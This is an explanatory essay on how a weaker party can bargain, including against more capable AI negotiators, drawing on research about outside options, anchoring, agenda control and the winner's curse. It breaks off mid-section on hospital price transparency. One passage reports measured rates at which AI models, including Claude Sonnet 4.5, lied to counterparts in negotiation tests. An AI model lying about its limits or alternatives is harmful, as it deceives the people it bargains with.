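# Bargaining from weakness with a more capable AI counterpart

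## What makes a negotiator weak, and what anchoring and agenda control are

People bargain when each of them could gain from a deal but they still have to settle its terms. Economists have mostly studied what rational parties would agree on, while psychologists have mostly studied what real people agree on. The parties are seldom equal. One may need the deal more, know less about it, or be worse at haggling. The stronger party may now be an AI system, since these systems can bargain in ordinary language and already outperform trained people on some tasks.

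Anchoring and agenda control are both reputed to help the weaker side in a negotiation. Anchoring means stating a number, usually an opening offer, that pulls later offers and the final price towards it. Agenda control is the power to decide who may make proposals, on what, in what order, and what happens if no proposal passes. How much either tool helps against a more capable counterpart depends partly on the kind of weakness, and a house sale can illustrate the different kinds.

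### One house sale

The seller has a firm offer of $300,000 from someone else. That offer is her outside option, which is what a party gets if the two sides reach no deal. Negotiation textbooks call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The buyer's outside option is a similar house nearby, and because of it he would pay at most $500,000 for this one. These two amounts are the reservation prices, the worst prices at which each party still prefers this deal to its outside option. The range between them is the bargaining zone. If the seller's other offer were $520,000, there would be no zone, and both sides should walk away.

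At a price of 450, the seller gets 150 more than her outside option, and the buyer pays 50 less than his limit. The two gains add up to 200 at every price in the zone. This total is the surplus, and a party's share is the fraction of it that the party gets, which here is 75% for the seller. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI systems, uses the same definitions for deals with many terms. Each party's gain is the value of the deal to that party minus its outside option, and its share is that gain divided by the sum of both gains.

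Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the best-known answer to where in the zone the price should fall. The parties should settle on the deal that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

where $u$ is what the deal is worth to a party and $d$ is what that party gets without it. For the house this is $(p - 300)(500 - p)$. A price of 450 gives 150 × 50 = 7,500, and a price of 400 gives 100 × 100 = 10,000, which no other price can beat. Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other deal may leave both sides better off. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway must not change the result. And if the two positions mirror each other, the gains must be equal. When money measures the gains of both sides, as here, the formula always comes down to an equal split of the surplus.

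If the seller's other offer falls to 200, the surplus grows to 300 and the product $(p - 200)(500 - p)$ peaks at 350, so the seller gets 50 less for the same house from the same buyer. Her share of the surplus is still exactly half. A party's share is therefore a poor guide to this sort of loss, because it can stay the same while the party gets much less money.

The best alternative is not always the right value for $d$. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers in which a party can leave after rejecting an offer. In that model, an alternative has no effect unless it beats what the party would get by staying. Suppose keeping the house is worth 200 to the seller, so that she and the buyer are heading for a price of 350. A rival offer of 300 changes nothing, because the buyer knows she would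 not give up 350 to take it. A rival offer of 380 raises the price only to 380. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested this prediction against the usual Nash calculation in the laboratory, and the prediction performed well. The split at 400 fits best where talks could collapse at any moment and leave both sides with their alternatives.

### Three kinds of weakness

Nash assumed that bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences, so in his model a bargainer is weak mainly when their outside option is poor. Binmore and colleagues recount that economists before Nash tended to attribute the result to a vague "bargaining ability". Nash's assumptions made the problem tractable, but a lack of information or skill can cost a seller as much as a poor outside option does.

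The poor outside option has already cost her 50. Impatience hurts her in a similar way, by making it worse to go without a deal. If offers follow each other quickly and delay shrinks the seller's gains twice as fast as the buyer's, the model of Binmore and colleagues gives her a third of the surplus. With the original offer of 300 in hand, she would get a price of 367.

Suppose instead that she is patient and still has the 300, but wrongly believes that the buyer will stop at 400. She proposes 350 as the fair middle of a zone from 300 to 400, and the buyer, who would have paid 500, accepts. The middle of the real zone is 400, so her mistake costs her 50, just as the worse alternative did. A buyer who does not know about a leaking roof loses money in a similar way. The other side can also cause such errors by lying about its limit or its rival offers. Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge to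 look for lies in negotiations between AI systems. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the lie rate was 23.3% in deals with several issues and 50.4% in pure price haggling, where the other side can rarely check a story about costs or outside quotes.

The remaining factors are matters of skill, including reading the other side, timing concessions, and not giving ground merely because the other party keeps asking. A difference in skill is a capability gap, and Zhu and colleagues measured something close to one. Business students at the end of a negotiation course sold a property to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and neither side knew the other's outside option. Over 68 sessions, the students got 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 60.3%. In the house example, the students' share would mean a price of 379 instead of 400.

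Some of those 21 may come from roles rather than skill, since the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Roles can matter a lot. In a different price-only scenario, played between AI systems, the same researchers' estimates imply that one role gets roughly 60% of the surplus when the players are equally skilled. In a job negotiation with several issues, students who had just been coached for that kind of task got 53.8% against GPT-5, a lead too small to distinguish from chance.

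A negotiator can have one of the three weaknesses without the others, and one can hide another. A seller whose alternative has dropped to 200 may still get 400 if the buyer still believes in the offer of 300. A very capable AI buyer may be acting for a company that has nowhere else to buy. The AI's skill doesn't improve the company's outside option, and a seller who mistakes that skill for a good outside option will concede more than she has to.

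### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate a percentage. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25, and people who saw 65 guessed 45, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

In a negotiation, the anchor is usually the first offer, meaning the first concrete proposal. The party who speaks first may not make the first offer, since they can open with a question and let the other side name a number. If the seller opens at 480 and the buyer replies with 320 as planned, meeting halfway gives 400. If hearing 480 makes the buyer reply with 350 instead, meeting halfway gives 415.

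Researchers disagree about why the buyer moves. Some explanations treat the pull as a bias in judgment, and *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main versions. In one, the buyer starts from 480, works downwards and stops too soon, at the first figure that looks plausible. In the other, the buyer thinks of whatever might justify 480, such as the large garden or the new bathrooms, and the house comes to seem worth more. A rival explanation is that the offer carries information. An ambitious opening suggests that the seller has other bidders and can do without this one, so the buyer raises his estimate of her reservation price. This is rational if sellers with good alternatives do open higher.

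Which explanation is right matters a lot when the counterpart is more capable. If anchoring is a bias, it should weaken as judgment improves. But even a perfect reasoner would respond to an offer that carried real information about the seller, unless it already knew what alternatives she had.

The evidence does not settle whether anchors work by conveying information or by biasing judgment. Of the 90 studies that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, only 11 had measured any mechanism. In their own two experiments, with about 2,100 people as buyers, higher opening offers made the seller look more powerful, and buyers who saw a more powerful seller made higher counteroffers. That fits the information account. Contrary to what the bias account predicts, buyers who faced higher offers reported thinking less about the merits of what they were buying and moving further from the seller's number. This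 is weak evidence against a bias, though, because their actual counteroffers still rose with the anchor, and people may be bad judges of their own adjustment. More capable reasoning has not obviously removed the effect. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices between leading AI models still clustered near the opening proposal.

An opening offer can also reveal information about the party that makes it. In the three experiments of *The Information-anchoring model of first-offers* (2016), opening first helped as long as the offer hid which issues mattered most to the sender. When the offer revealed them, selfish recipients pretended to care about issues that meant little to them, "conceded" those, and came out ahead. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017) examines bargaining over price alone, where a gap in information can turn the first offer into a disadvantage, as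 it did for the seller who proposed 350 to a buyer with a limit of 500. *On the first-offer dilemma in bargaining and negotiations* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that opening gives a strategic advantage and waiting an informational one, so the better choice depends on which is larger. A negotiator who is weak because they don't know the other side's limit should therefore be warier of opening than one who is weak because they have a poor alternative.

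### Agenda control

The right to make proposals is the most valuable part of an agenda. The proposer makes an offer, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If only the buyer may propose, he can offer 301, and the seller does better to accept than to fall back on 300. If only the seller may propose, she can ask for 499. Binmore and colleagues note that models with a single proposer give that party all the bargaining power, and they set these models aside because such models hardly resemble bargaining as people usually understand it.

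Turn-taking shrinks the advantage. Suppose that each refusal causes a delay that reduces the surplus to a fraction $\delta$ of what it was, and that a responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round. If a proposer can expect a share $x$, refusing is worth $\delta x$ to the responder, so the proposer has to offer exactly that much. Then $1 - x = \delta x$, which gives $x = 1/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta$ at 0.9, a seller who proposes first gets 52.6% of the surplus and a price of 405. If the buyer proposes first, the price is 395. This first-mover advantage disappears as the delay between offers approaches zero. It arises between perfectly rational players who know everything about each other, so it doesn't depend on anchoring, even though both reward making the first offer.

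An agenda determines which issues and options the parties negotiate, and in what order. A home seller who keeps the furniture and the moving date out of the talks limits them to price. A buyer who settles the price before anyone mentions repairs can then ask for them as an extra.

The default is the outcome if no proposal passes. In an ordinary sale, each party then takes its outside option, but the rules can set a different default. If a clause sends a failed negotiation to an appraiser whose price binds both sides, and both expect that price to be 420, the seller will refuse anything lower, whether the rival offer is 300 or 200. The agenda-setter model in political science combines a default set by the rules with one party's sole right to propose.

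None of this works unless the rule is binding. Binmore and colleagues, like the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt how often negotiators can commit themselves. When a buyer calls 301 his last offer, the seller can treat it as bluster unless the buyer would be better off walking away. Small details of procedure matter too. If a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a telephone negotiation, their theory no longer gives a single prediction. The threat to leave works in some of the possible outcomes and fails in others.

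Anchoring depends on how the counterpart thinks, while agenda control depends on rules that the counterpart has to follow whatever it thinks. A buyer who knows that the seller's alternative is 300 has no reason to raise his offer because she said 480. If only the seller may propose, the same knowledge hardly helps him, since 499 is still better than his outside option. Staying calm may even make him easier to constrain. People who get an outrageous offer grow angry, and in the experiments of Petrowsky and colleagues anger was the strongest predictor of an expected breakdown, whereas a purely calculating responder takes any offer that beats the alternative. A more capable counterpart can still challenge the rules, by arguing for a different procedure or by finding an option that the agenda does not exclude.

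### Language models as negotiators

A language model is an AI system trained to predict and produce text. To make one negotiate, a user tells it its role, its outside option and what each possible term is worth, then relays messages between it and the other side. A model that acts on someone's behalf is called an agent. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and a program converts the agreed terms into payoffs. Companies already use AI negotiators, such as chatbots that settle terms with suppliers.

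The outside option of such an agent belongs to whoever deploys it, and so does much of its information. The model supplies most of the skill, though software around it can add some. Zhu and colleagues gave their models one component that tracks what the other side seems to want and another that plans each round. This helped weaker models a great deal and the strongest ones only a little.

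## First offers by people with poor alternatives

A seller cannot improve a poor alternative by talking, but she can make the first offer. In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) reported three experiments on how first offers affect outcomes. Pairs of people bargained over price alone, for instance in the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. The side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the settlement.

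The advantage of making the first offer disappeared when the recipient focused on any one of three things that conflicted with the offer: the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's reservation price, or the recipient's own ideal price. Galinsky explains in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* that a high offer draws attention to an item's merits and away from its flaws. A recipient who asks what the other side would settle for thinks of those flaws again.

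This is awkward for a seller with a poor alternative, because she does not want the buyer to think about that alternative. A buyer who does resists her first offer and may also work out how little she would accept. The people in these experiments needed a prompt to reason that way, but a more capable negotiator would probably do it without one.

Even so, weak negotiators can gain by making the first offer. *The Remarkable Robustness of the First-Offer Effect* (Gunia, Swaab and colleagues, 2013) reports four studies. In the last two, negotiators with little power did better if they made the first offer, whether they were discussing one issue or several. However, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Power and Negotiation*, Joe Magee and colleagues found that people with weak alternatives were less likely to make the first offer than people with strong ones. So when people who make first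 offers do well outside the laboratory, part of the reason may be that they had better alternatives to begin with.

### A weak alternative and none at all

In 1975 the sports agent Leigh Steinberg negotiated a first contract for the quarterback Steve Bartkowski, who could play only for the Atlanta Falcons. Steinberg opened at $750,000, which outraged the club, and settled for $600,000, the most any rookie in the league had received. Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) begin *Anchors weigh more than power* with this story and suggest that Bartkowski might have done worse if he had also had a rival offer of $100,000. Yet when they asked 101 people whether they would rather negotiate a job offer with an unattractive alternative or with none, 92% chose the unattractive alternative.

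"Anchors Weigh More Than Power" (Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) argues that having an alternative affects a seller in two ways. It gives her power, because she can walk away, and it gives her a number to start from. If that number is low, she asks for less. A seller with no alternative has less power but also no low number to start from.

In the first experiment, 288 people imagined selling a used CD. Some had no other buyer, some had an offer of $2 and some had an offer of $8. Each person named an opening price and rate how powerful they felt. Those with no other buyer felt the least powerful, but they asked for $7.61 on average, compared with $4.57 in the $2 group and $11.02 in the $8 group. Their opening prices also varied about three times as much as those in the $2 group, as one would expect from people with no offer to start from.

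A second version used a salary negotiation and gave everyone an industry report listing an average salary of $60,000. Applicants with no other offer asked for $59,610, and applicants with an offer of $40,000 asked for $54,705. The gap was smaller than in the first version, probably because applicants with no offer anchored on the published average. Having no alternative seems to help mainly by leaving people free to anchor on a better number.

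To test the effect in real bargaining, the researchers paired French students to haggle face to face over a Starbucks mug. All the students had looked up the shop price, €8.90, some days earlier. Just before the meeting, a research assistant posing as another buyer phoned each seller and either offered €1.50 or said he wasn't interested. In the 42 pairs analysed, sellers without an offer opened at €10.94 and sold for €7.79, while those with the €1.50 offer opened at €4.39 and sold for €3.73. Once the researchers took the first offer into account, the alternative had no remaining effect on the price.

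The €1.50 bid could be evidence as well as an anchor. It gives the seller some information about what buyers will pay, so asking for less may be sensible. The known shop price weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out. A third experiment addresses it better because it changed what sellers thought about without changing their information. In 139 pairs, an antique dealer sold a sugar bowl to a collector who could pay up to €3,000. The dealer had no other offer, an offer of €45 or an offer of €450, and received written instructions to concentrate either on that alternative or on a target price.

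| Seller's alternative | First offer, thinking about the alternative | Final price | First offer, thinking about the target | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €730 | €619 | €771 | €678 |
| €45 | €525 | €430 | €665 | €581 |
| €450 | €750 | €658 | €788 | €678 |

Dealers who thought about their alternative lost €189 by having €45 to fall back on. Those who thought about a target lost €97, which could be due to chance. But that average is still about half the original loss, so it is safer to conclude that a target reduces the loss than that it eliminates it.

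In the bottom row, an offer of €450 got the dealer hardly more than no offer at all. The outside-option rule of Binmore and colleagues predicts this, because a dealer already heading for €619 can't credibly threaten to take €450 instead. By the same rule, a perfectly rational dealer would have ignored an offer of €45. The loss therefore comes from the dealer's own judgment, and a seller can use the same remedy, fixing a target before the talks, whether the buyer is a novice or an expert.

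Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab, in *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, found that giving people several alternatives instead of one led them to underestimate both their own reservation price and their opponent's, and to make lower demands.

The benefit of having no alternative shrinks when the opponent is strong. In a last experiment, 379 people again named a price for the CD. When they knew nothing about the buyer's alternatives, sellers without another offer asked for $9.55 and sellers with the $2 offer asked for $4.99. Sellers who knew that the buyer could get the CD elsewhere for $5 had a low price in mind and a good reason to take it seriously. They asked for $5.36 without another offer and $4.10 with one, and the difference was no longer significant.

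These experiments also favored the weak side in other ways. The researchers always had the seller make the first offer, and every pair that bargained reached a deal. Buyers were told nothing about the seller's alternative, so unlike a well-informed buyer, they couldn't tell whether an opening offer of €730 came from a dealer with no alternative or from one with an alternative worth €450.

### The pooled evidence

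In 2005, Orr and Guthrie published the first meta-analysis of anchoring in negotiation, which pooled 19 effects from earlier studies and found that anchors had a medium-to-large influence on sale prices. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*, note that the influence was only a little weaker among experienced or better-informed people, which matters for anyone hoping to anchor an expert. But some of the anchors in the meta-analysis were not first offers, and it covered only prices, leaving out negotiations that ended without a deal.

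Petrowsky and colleagues analyzed 374 effects and separated two questions that negotiators often treat as one: whether to make the first offer, and how high to make it. People who made the first offer did better than those who waited by 0.42 standard deviations, so the average opener did better than about two thirds of those who went second. The size of the first offer correlated with the outcome at 0.62. In experiments that assigned ambitious or moderate first offers, people who made ambitious ones did better by 1.14 standard deviations.

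The advantage of making the first offer is less certain than the other two results. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this with several methods, their estimates of that advantage fell to between slightly below zero and 0.32. The correlation between first offer and outcome stayed at 0.37 or more. The experimental advantage of ambitious first offers stayed at 0.32 or more, though one of the corrected estimates was no longer significant. The amount of the first offer therefore does seem to matter, but merely going first may bring little or no advantage.

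Their own two preregistered experiments support the second half of that claim. They randomly assigned opening offers of $21 million to $36 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the offers explained about 13% of the variation in buyers' first counteroffers. When the sale involved several issues, the offers explained about 7%.

### When an ambitious opening backfires

Revealing one's priorities is also risky when both sides want the same thing. Suppose the house seller and her buyer would both like to complete the sale in June. She opens at 480 with completion in June. He now knows that she wants June too, so he can pretend that it is a serious inconvenience and ask for 20 off the price in return. If he had opened by proposing June, she could have used the same tactic to ask for a higher price.

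Loschelder and colleagues tested this with MBA students who had management experience. The Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move* reports that the students played financial officers negotiating the sale price and transfer date of a pharmaceutical plant. In some pairs, the two sides wanted different dates. When they wanted the same date, a first offer could reveal this, and the resulting bluffs could turn the advantage of going first into a disadvantage.

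The studies pooled by Petrowsky and colleagues do not show this reversal on average. The opener's advantage was 0.55 standard deviations when price was the only issue and 0.21 when there were three or more issues, though the smaller figure is compatible with zero. A weak seller can avoid the reversal by opening with an offer on price alone and not mentioning the date until she has heard what the buyer wants.

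The more serious risk is that there is no deal. In two experiments, Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012), in *Starting high and ending with nothing*, found that extreme first offers offended people and made some of them walk away, mainly those with little power. A strong buyer is therefore less likely to leave in anger when a weak seller makes an extreme offer, but a weak party who receives one may take offence and give up a deal that she needs.

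Petrowsky and colleagues found the same effect across seven studies of price-only negotiations, where ambitious openings increased failed talks by 0.42 standard deviations. They also point out that researchers have often dropped failed talks before comparing prices. Averaging only completed deals makes an aggressive opening look better than it is, most of all for people who have nothing to fall back on.

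An experiment on startup funding shows how the two effects trade off. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining*, Kagan, Hyndman and Qi (2026) had 290 people bargain as entrepreneurs and investors. In the simplest version, one investor could put in 200 units. The funded startup would return 2,200 with a probability of 20% and otherwise 200, so it was worth 600 on average. The two sides had 90 seconds to agree on how to divide the ownership. They could exchange offers but no messages, and either could make the first offer. If they failed to agree, the investor kept the 200, and the entrepreneur got nothing in one group and 160 in another.

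Entrepreneurs who opened with a generous offer were more likely to reach a deal but got a smaller share of the business. Agreements were usually about halfway between the two opening positions. Entrepreneurs with no outside option got 43.3% of the business when they made a deal, and 17% of their negotiations failed. Those with an outside option worth 160 got 48.4% when they made a deal, and 22% of their negotiations failed.

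These numbers allow a rough calculation of how much risk an ambitious opening is worth. If $q$ is the chance of a deal, $s$ the entrepreneur's share of the business and $d$ the outside option, the entrepreneur can expect

$$600\,q\,s + (1-q)\,d$$

An entrepreneur with nothing to fall back on gains about 5 units from an extra percentage point of the business and loses 2.6 units for each percentage point drop in the chance of a deal. Asking for one more point is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a deal by less than 1.9 points. With an outside option of 160, the limit is about 3.6 points, because the entrepreneur loses less if the talks fail. The weaker entrepreneur can justify only about half as much risk for the same gain, so having no alternative is a reason to open lower, contrary to the advice to open high because one has nothing to lose.

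The weak entrepreneurs nevertheless did better than theory predicts. Nash's formula gives them a third of the business, since the investor has to recover 200 before there is any surplus to split, and gives the stronger entrepreneurs 46.7%. Lacking an outside option should therefore have reduced an entrepreneur's share by about 13 percentage points, but the actual reduction was 5. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to a habit of dividing ownership equally. Investors responded modestly to the entrepreneur's position, opening about six points lower when the entrepreneur had an outside option. A norm of fairness protected the weak side, which might do worse against a counterpart that did not share the norm.

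### When the opponent chooses the number

Most anchoring experiments outside negotiation use a number that is random or comes from the experimenter. A bargainer knows that the other side's number serves the other side's interests, and might discount it. De Haan and Linde tested this in Maastricht with groups of three. In each group, a seller with a private production cost made a single take-it-or-leave-it price offer to a shop, whose two partners would share any profit from reselling the product. Before naming the price, most sellers had to say whether it would be higher or lower than a certain number. For some sellers, a computer drew the number at random. For others, one of the shop's partners chose it, sometimes the partner who would decide on the offer.

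Each additional point in a random number raised the seller's price by about 0.22 points. The increase was 0.31 points when the number was chosen by the buyer who would decide on the offer, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. Sellers showed no sign of discounting a number because an opponent had picked it. They also didn't respond more strongly when the person who picked it knew what the product would sell for, which counts against the idea that they were treating the number as information about that price. With only about 30 sellers in each condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

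Sellers who relied more on random numbers in a separate quiz, such as when guessing the population of Bergen, also relied more on the number in the negotiation. Susceptibility to anchoring therefore appears to be partly a personal trait, and de Haan and Linde cite earlier work in which people of lower cognitive ability were easier to anchor. This is some reason to expect anchors to work less well against a more capable opponent, although opening offers do influence language models.

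The buyers who set the numbers earned no more than buyers who could not. Sellers asked for 772 on average when the deciding buyer had set the number and 749 when there was no number, so the buyers evidently did not set numbers low enough to help themselves. A number could also not make up for their weak position, since only the seller could propose. The seller earned about 167 points on average, while each partner in the shop earned 39.

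### Opening offers on eBay

Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from imagined scenarios, laboratories or classrooms. The largest body of evidence from a real market comes from eBay's Best Offer system, where a seller posts a price, a buyer can offer less, and the seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020) studied bargaining over more than 25 million listings and found that better outside options led to better results. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement. In the others, people responded to concessions with concessions of their own, and they clearly preferred to make and accept offers halfway between the last two.

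If an item is listed at $100 and the buyer offers $60, the midpoint, $80, is a natural final price. If the buyer offers $80, the price is more likely to end up at $90. Low opening offers go with low final prices, as they do in the laboratory, but this could happen even if the offers didn't change anyone's judgment of what the item is worth.

A low first offer can go with a low final price even if it doesn't change what the seller thinks the item is worth. A seller who always splits the difference, for example, will settle for less after a low offer. De Haan and Linde explain that a buyer who values the item highly opens higher because he has more to lose if talks break down, and he would have paid more anyway. The item's condition can also affect both the offer and the final price, since a scratched camera attracts lower offers and sells for less. Finally, the seller may infer from a low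 offer that the buyer has other sellers to turn to, and she may be right to lower her price.

The startup data show how badly such a pattern can mislead. In 2,747 funding rounds of American software companies, Kagan and colleagues found that startups with more investors tended to give up a smaller combined share, which suggests that founders gain by bargaining with several at once. But when the researchers assigned the number of investors themselves, entrepreneurs without an outside option kept 43.3% of the business with a single investor and only 34.8% when they had to agree with two who each held half the money. In the real market, better startups may attract more investors and also get better terms. Similarly, eBay buyers who open low and pay little may be the ones who could most easily have bought elsewhere.

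## Buyers who know less than the seller

A buyer who misjudges the seller's limit may pay more than he had to for something still worth the price to him, but one who doesn't know what he is buying can end up worse off than if he had made no deal. Economists call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes how Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students guessed on average that a jar was worth $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, because the highest bidders were often those who had guessed far too high.

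A buyer with no rivals can still suffer the winner's curse if the seller knows more than he does and agrees only to prices that suit her. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) extended the idea to such negotiations in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*. Their best-known problem is called "Acquiring a Company".

### Acquiring a Company

A buyer wants to take over a company that is drilling for oil. Each share is worth $v$ dollars to the present owner, where $v$ depends on the drilling and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer would run the company better, so each share is worth $1.5v$ to him. He makes a single offer of $b$ dollars per share before he knows how the drilling went. The owner does know, and accepts any offer of at least $v$.

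Most people reason that a share is worth 50 to the owner on average and therefore 75 to the buyer, so that any price in between should leave both sides with a profit. The trouble is that the owner doesn't accept at random. She accepts an offer of $b$ only if $v$ is no higher than $b$. Among the companies that the buyer actually gets, $v$ is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to $b$, and averages $b/2$. Such a company is worth one and a half times that to the buyer, or $0.75b$, and he has paid $b$. His average result from an accepted bid is

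$$1.5 \times \frac{b}{2} - b = -0.25b$$

If the buyer bids 60, the owner refuses in the 40% of cases where $v$ is above 60, so the buyer misses all the most valuable companies. In the other 60%, the company is worth an average of 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15 on average. Counting refusals as zero, the buyer's average loss is 9.

Every positive bid loses money on average, so the buyer's best bid is zero, even though the company is always worth more to him than to the owner and a sale would create an average surplus of 25. In the house sale, a mistake about the other side's limit changed how the parties divided the surplus. Here the buyer's ignorance prevents a sale, so the whole surplus is lost. He could break even only if the company were worth twice as much to him as to the owner.

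### What people bid

Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who could win or lose money. According to Thaler, more than 90% of each group made a positive bid, and most people bid between 50 and 75. Bids were only somewhat lower when money was at stake.

Practice hardly helps buyers avoid the winner's curse. In *Evaluation of Learning in the Bilateral Winner's Curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1988) found that the curse persisted even when people had repeated attempts with feedback. Thaler describes a 1987 experiment by Sheryl Weiner with Bazerman and Carroll, in which 69 business students at Northwestern University played 20 rounds for money. After each round, they learned what the company had been worth, whether the owner had accepted and how much they had made or lost. Five students learned to bid a dollar or less, on average by round 8.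 The others showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose slightly towards the end.

In *Overcoming the winner's curse*, Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf partly blame how much the results vary from round to round. Bidding 60 every round loses money on average, but it produces a loss in only 40% of rounds. In another 40% the owner refuses and nothing happens, and in the remaining 20%, when $v$ is between 40 and 60, the bidder makes a profit of up to 30.

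It is less clear what people get wrong in the first place. Samuelson and Bazerman thought that negotiators act as if the other side had the same information as they do. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned a similar idea into a model. Their bidder correctly predicts how often the owner will accept, but underestimates how far her decision depends on what she knows. In the extreme case he expects the company to be worth 75 to him whoever sells it. He then maximises

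$$\frac{b}{100}\,(75 - b)$$

and bids 37.5, which is still well below what most people bid.

Buyers overbid even when there is no seller to misjudge. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) replaced the seller with 100 cards, numbered 0 to 99, face down on a screen. A participant named a bid and turned over a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card, the participant paid the bid and received 1.5 times the card's number. Otherwise nothing happened. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks, and in every version at least 60% of the bids were above zero.

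In a simpler version, half the cards showed 0 and half showed 99. The only sensible bids were 0, which was safe, and 99, which gave equal chances of winning 49.5 and losing 99. Many people still bid too high. But when Charness and Levin presented the same options as plain lotteries, with the odds and payoffs spelled out, about 80% chose correctly. So most people turn down a bad gamble when they can see it, but they find it hard to work out beforehand what they could infer from a successful bid.

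The loss of $0.25b$ is therefore a failure of skill, though it arises only because the buyer lacks information. A more capable buyer would foresee the loss and bid nothing. He would still miss the average surplus of 25, because he cannot work out what the drilling found by reasoning alone.

Experience seems to teach bidders to avoid the winner's curse only in narrow settings. Thaler reports that construction managers who bid for contracts all the time did no better than students in a laboratory auction. Dyer, Kagel and Levin, who ran the study, suspected that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade. Charness and Levin cite a similar result from Harrison and List, whose experienced bidders largely avoided the curse in a familiar role but often fell for it in an unfamiliar one.

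### When a quick yes is bad news

Anchoring is less useful against someone who already knows what the thing is worth. In "Acquiring a Company", a confident bid of 60 affects which owners accept, but not what any owner thinks her company is worth. Two thirds of the owners who accept have a company worth less than 60 to the buyer, so the buyer usually overpays when the bid succeeds.

The Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating* illustrates the curse with someone who buys a rug for far less than expected. Most people in that position feel uneasy, because the seller's agreement suggests that the rug isn't as good as they thought.

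How bad an immediate yes is depends on what the person making the offer didn't know. The house seller who asked for too little got one, but she still did better than her rival offer. Now suppose a buyer offers 400 without knowing whether the roof leaks, and the house is worth 500 to him if the roof is sound but only 350 if it leaks. A seller with a sound roof may well hold out for more, but one with a leaking roof will accept immediately, and the buyer will lose 50.

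A buyer who waits for the seller to name a price has the same problem. If every owner whose company is worth 60 or less to her asks for 60, a buyer who agrees gets the same mix of companies as one who offered 60, and loses the same 15 on average. In either case, the buyer needs to consider what the seller's willingness to sell at that price reveals about the company's value.

Real sellers may be more lenient than this calculation assumes. Samuelson and Bazerman found that informed sellers who could make the offers failed to take full advantage of what they knew. A badly informed buyer has some protection when the seller also makes mistakes, but he can't count on those mistakes from a more capable seller.

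### Car buyers who looked up the dealer's costs

New-car buyers are much less uncertain about quality than about the lowest price the dealer will accept. Around 2000, American buyers could suddenly learn a good deal about that price online. Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso (2006), in *How the Internet Lowers Prices*, combined a survey of buyers with records of what they had paid. They found that the Internet lowered prices in two ways. Buyers could look up the dealer's invoice price, and online buying services referred them to dealers who then competed for the sale or at least quoted a price up front. Together the two effects cut prices by 1.5%.

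That saving equaled 22% of the dealers' average gross profit on a vehicle. On a $20,000 car, the buyer would save $300, compared with a gross profit of about $1,360.

Among car buyers who disliked bargaining, those who had gathered information about the car they eventually bought paid 1.5% less than they otherwise would have, while buyers who enjoyed bargaining gained nothing from such information. Perhaps the buyers who enjoyed bargaining were already getting by persistence the lower prices that the others got with information from the web. The result suggests that price information can partly make up for weakness in bargaining, although enjoying bargaining is not the same as being good at it.

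Buyers chose whether to go online, so those who did may already have been better at getting low prices. Virginia Postrel's column *How Much Is That Civic Online?* mentions a result that makes this less likely. The same researchers found that users of referral services saved about 2% both in 1999, when about 12% of shoppers used them, and in 2002, when 58% did. If the savings had come from the first users' unusual skill, they should have shrunk as ordinary shoppers joined.

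Some of the saving had causes other than better information. Only about one dealer in five had a contract with a referral service, and these contracts encouraged dealers to sell many cars at fairly low prices. A shopper with several such quotes has a better outside option as well as better information. Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso (2001), in *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, point out that buying online also removes cues that salespeople use to judge how much a customer is willing to pay.

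### Hospitals that saw each other's prices

Unlike car buyers, who are amateurs and bargain every few years, hospitals employ professionals to negotiate with their suppliers. Even so, different hospitals pay very different prices for the same product. *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (Grennan and Swanson, 2020) studied what happened when hospitals joined PriceGuide, a service that showed them what other hospitals were paying.

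To explain why this might help, they use a model in which a hospital and a supplier take turns to make offers, as in the earlier example of turn-taking. If the hospital makes the first offer, the supplier's share of the surplus is

$$\frac{\delta_S\,(1-\delta_B)}{1-\delta_B\,\delta_S}$$

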